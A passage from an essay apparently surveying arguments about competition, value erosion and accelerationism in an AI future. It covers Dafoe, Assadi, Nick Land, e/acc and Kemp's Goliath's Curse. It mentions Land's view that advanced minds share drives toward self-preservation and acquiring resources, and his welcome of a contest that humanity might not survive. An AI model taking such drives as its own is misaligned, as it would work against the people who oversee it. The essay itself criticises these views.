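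One objection is that life has improved greatly over the last two centuries, although competition was intense for much of that time. Dafoe replies that industrial machines made human labour more valuable, and that educated, free and supportive citizens made states rich and powerful. AI could end this if it replaced workers and governments no longer needed public support. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison, because their governments depend less on taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found that they tend to be less democratic, though other researchers dispute that oil is the cause.

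Erosion also depends on how much an extra advantage is worth. Dafoe notes that a country gains little from its 300th nuclear warhead once it can reliably retaliate, and that China kept fewer than 300 for decades, though it has since built many more. He worries that AI will have no similar point after which further gains matter little. If each improvement brings a large advantage, rivals will still have a reason to give something up for the next one.

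Assadi says the result would count as an existential catastrophe if it fell drastically short of what was possible, even if it wasn't bad. He argues that being competitive and being good are different properties, and that it would be strange to assume they always go together. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, one worth 1,000 and the rest worth 10 each. Even if competition were ten times as likely to lead to the best future as to any other particular one, it would do so only about 9% of the time, and the rest of the time the world would get 1% of the value it could have had.

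This standard is very demanding. Even people who chose their future deliberately might miss the best one, so almost any future could count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp similarly complain that such definitions never specify how much value has to be lost before the loss counts as drastic. It may be more useful to ask whether competition produced something worse than people would have agreed on, because answering that doesn't require knowing the best possible future.

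Even if value erosion would be a catastrophe, working against it may not be the best use of effort. Assadi measures how tractable a problem is by how far its probability would fall if people worked on it. A problem whose risk would fall only from 20% to 19% is not very tractable. He suspects the drop would be small for value erosion, because the people most worried about it tend to believe that decisions have little influence on history.

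### Those who welcome the contest

The British philosopher Nick Land welcomes the process even if humanity doesn't survive it. He rejects Bostrom's view that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. In *Against Orthogonality*, which Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land observes that even supporters of this view expect advanced minds to share certain basic drives, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. He thinks every final value in nature began as such a drive, and he expects a mind devoted to increasing its own intelligence to beat any mind with a different purpose.

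Land's best argument is a dilemma about a pill that would make someone vastly more intelligent but might also change their values in ways they can't foresee. Land would take the pill. He argues that someone who refuses it protects their present values from the intelligence that might show those values to be mistaken.

But someone can trust reasoning without accepting an unpredictable change all at once. They could take smaller steps and examine each result, or study ethics first. Land's prediction about who would win is also doubtful. A mind with some other purpose has just as much reason to become more intelligent, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians have reason to use fast probes. And even if all values began as aids to survival, people need not value survival above everything else. Parental love evolved because it helped genes spread, but a parent who adopts a child isn't making a mistake.

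Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic against Land, objects to positions that make themselves immune to reasons. The objection is fair if Land lets competition decide which values are best, because no argument could then count against the values that win.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more cheerful movement that grew up on social media. Its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and the pseudonymous bayeslord, argue that matter tends to organize itself to capture and disperse usable energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing so (Beff Jezos and bayeslord 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*). The movement aims to follow what they call the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process.

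Their case against central control is much better than their physics. They argue that no planner can understand a society well enough to steer it, that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everyone below. They also appeal to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that selection raises average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If half the firms in an economy grow by 1% a year and half by 3%, average growth starts to rise by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms become a larger share of the economy. If the rates are 0% and 4%, it rises four times as fast. A regulator who held every firm to 2% would stop the improvement by removing the variance.

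This is a strong argument for letting people experiment, and it fits the worry that a world government would stagnate. But selection in the example increases growth, regardless of what the firms do to achieve it. Selection also uses up the variety it depends on, so someone who wanted to preserve variety might protect some of the losers.

The physical argument has the same weakness as the argument from inevitability. A reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. A physical tendency also doesn't determine how fast change happens. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressures, but diamonds take far longer than a human lifetime to turn into graphite. And if physics favoured acceleration so strongly, there would be little need for a movement to promote it.

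Jezos and bayeslord do not approve of whatever wins. They say nobody needs to worry about highly intelligent machines without consciousness, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the accusation that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness and identifies this prediction as a central crux. If the prediction is wrong, the contest could produce a universe that even its supporters would regret. Jezos and bayeslord offer little evidence for the prediction, and Bostrom's outsourcing uploads show how it might fail.

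### Goliath's curse

Luke Kemp draws nearly the opposite lesson from history in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls societies "Goliaths" when a few people dominate the rest, largely through the threat of violence. In his account, they arose where rulers could seize stored food such as grain, a minority could control the best weapons, and people could not easily leave. Goliaths then competed with one another for land, people and wealth, and this competition caused much of the harm in recorded history. The curse is that inequality and extraction also make these societies fragile, so they tend to collapse.

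Kemp's best evidence is about how ordinary people fared after a collapse. For example, people in parts of Europe grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell, which suggests that an empire could become more powerful while its subjects' health got worse. If so, competition selected for the ability to extract resources from people, and a civilization's technical achievements are a poor guide to how well its members lived.

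The health of survivors can be misleading, though. Suppose 100 people each produce 10 units of food and their rulers take 4, leaving them 6 each. After a collapse, 60 people are left, and each produces 8 units and keeps them all. The survivors are better fed and might grow taller, but 40 people are gone, and the survivors may have enough land because of that.

Kemp also has to explain why average life expectancy worldwide rose from roughly 30 years to more than 70 over the last two centuries, while powerful states competed fiercely. He can point out that colonized peoples suffered much of the harm, and that workers and voters had to fight for much of what they gained. He could also use Dafoe's explanation that rulers had to share more when they needed healthy, educated people to work and fight for them, and may share less once machines can do both.
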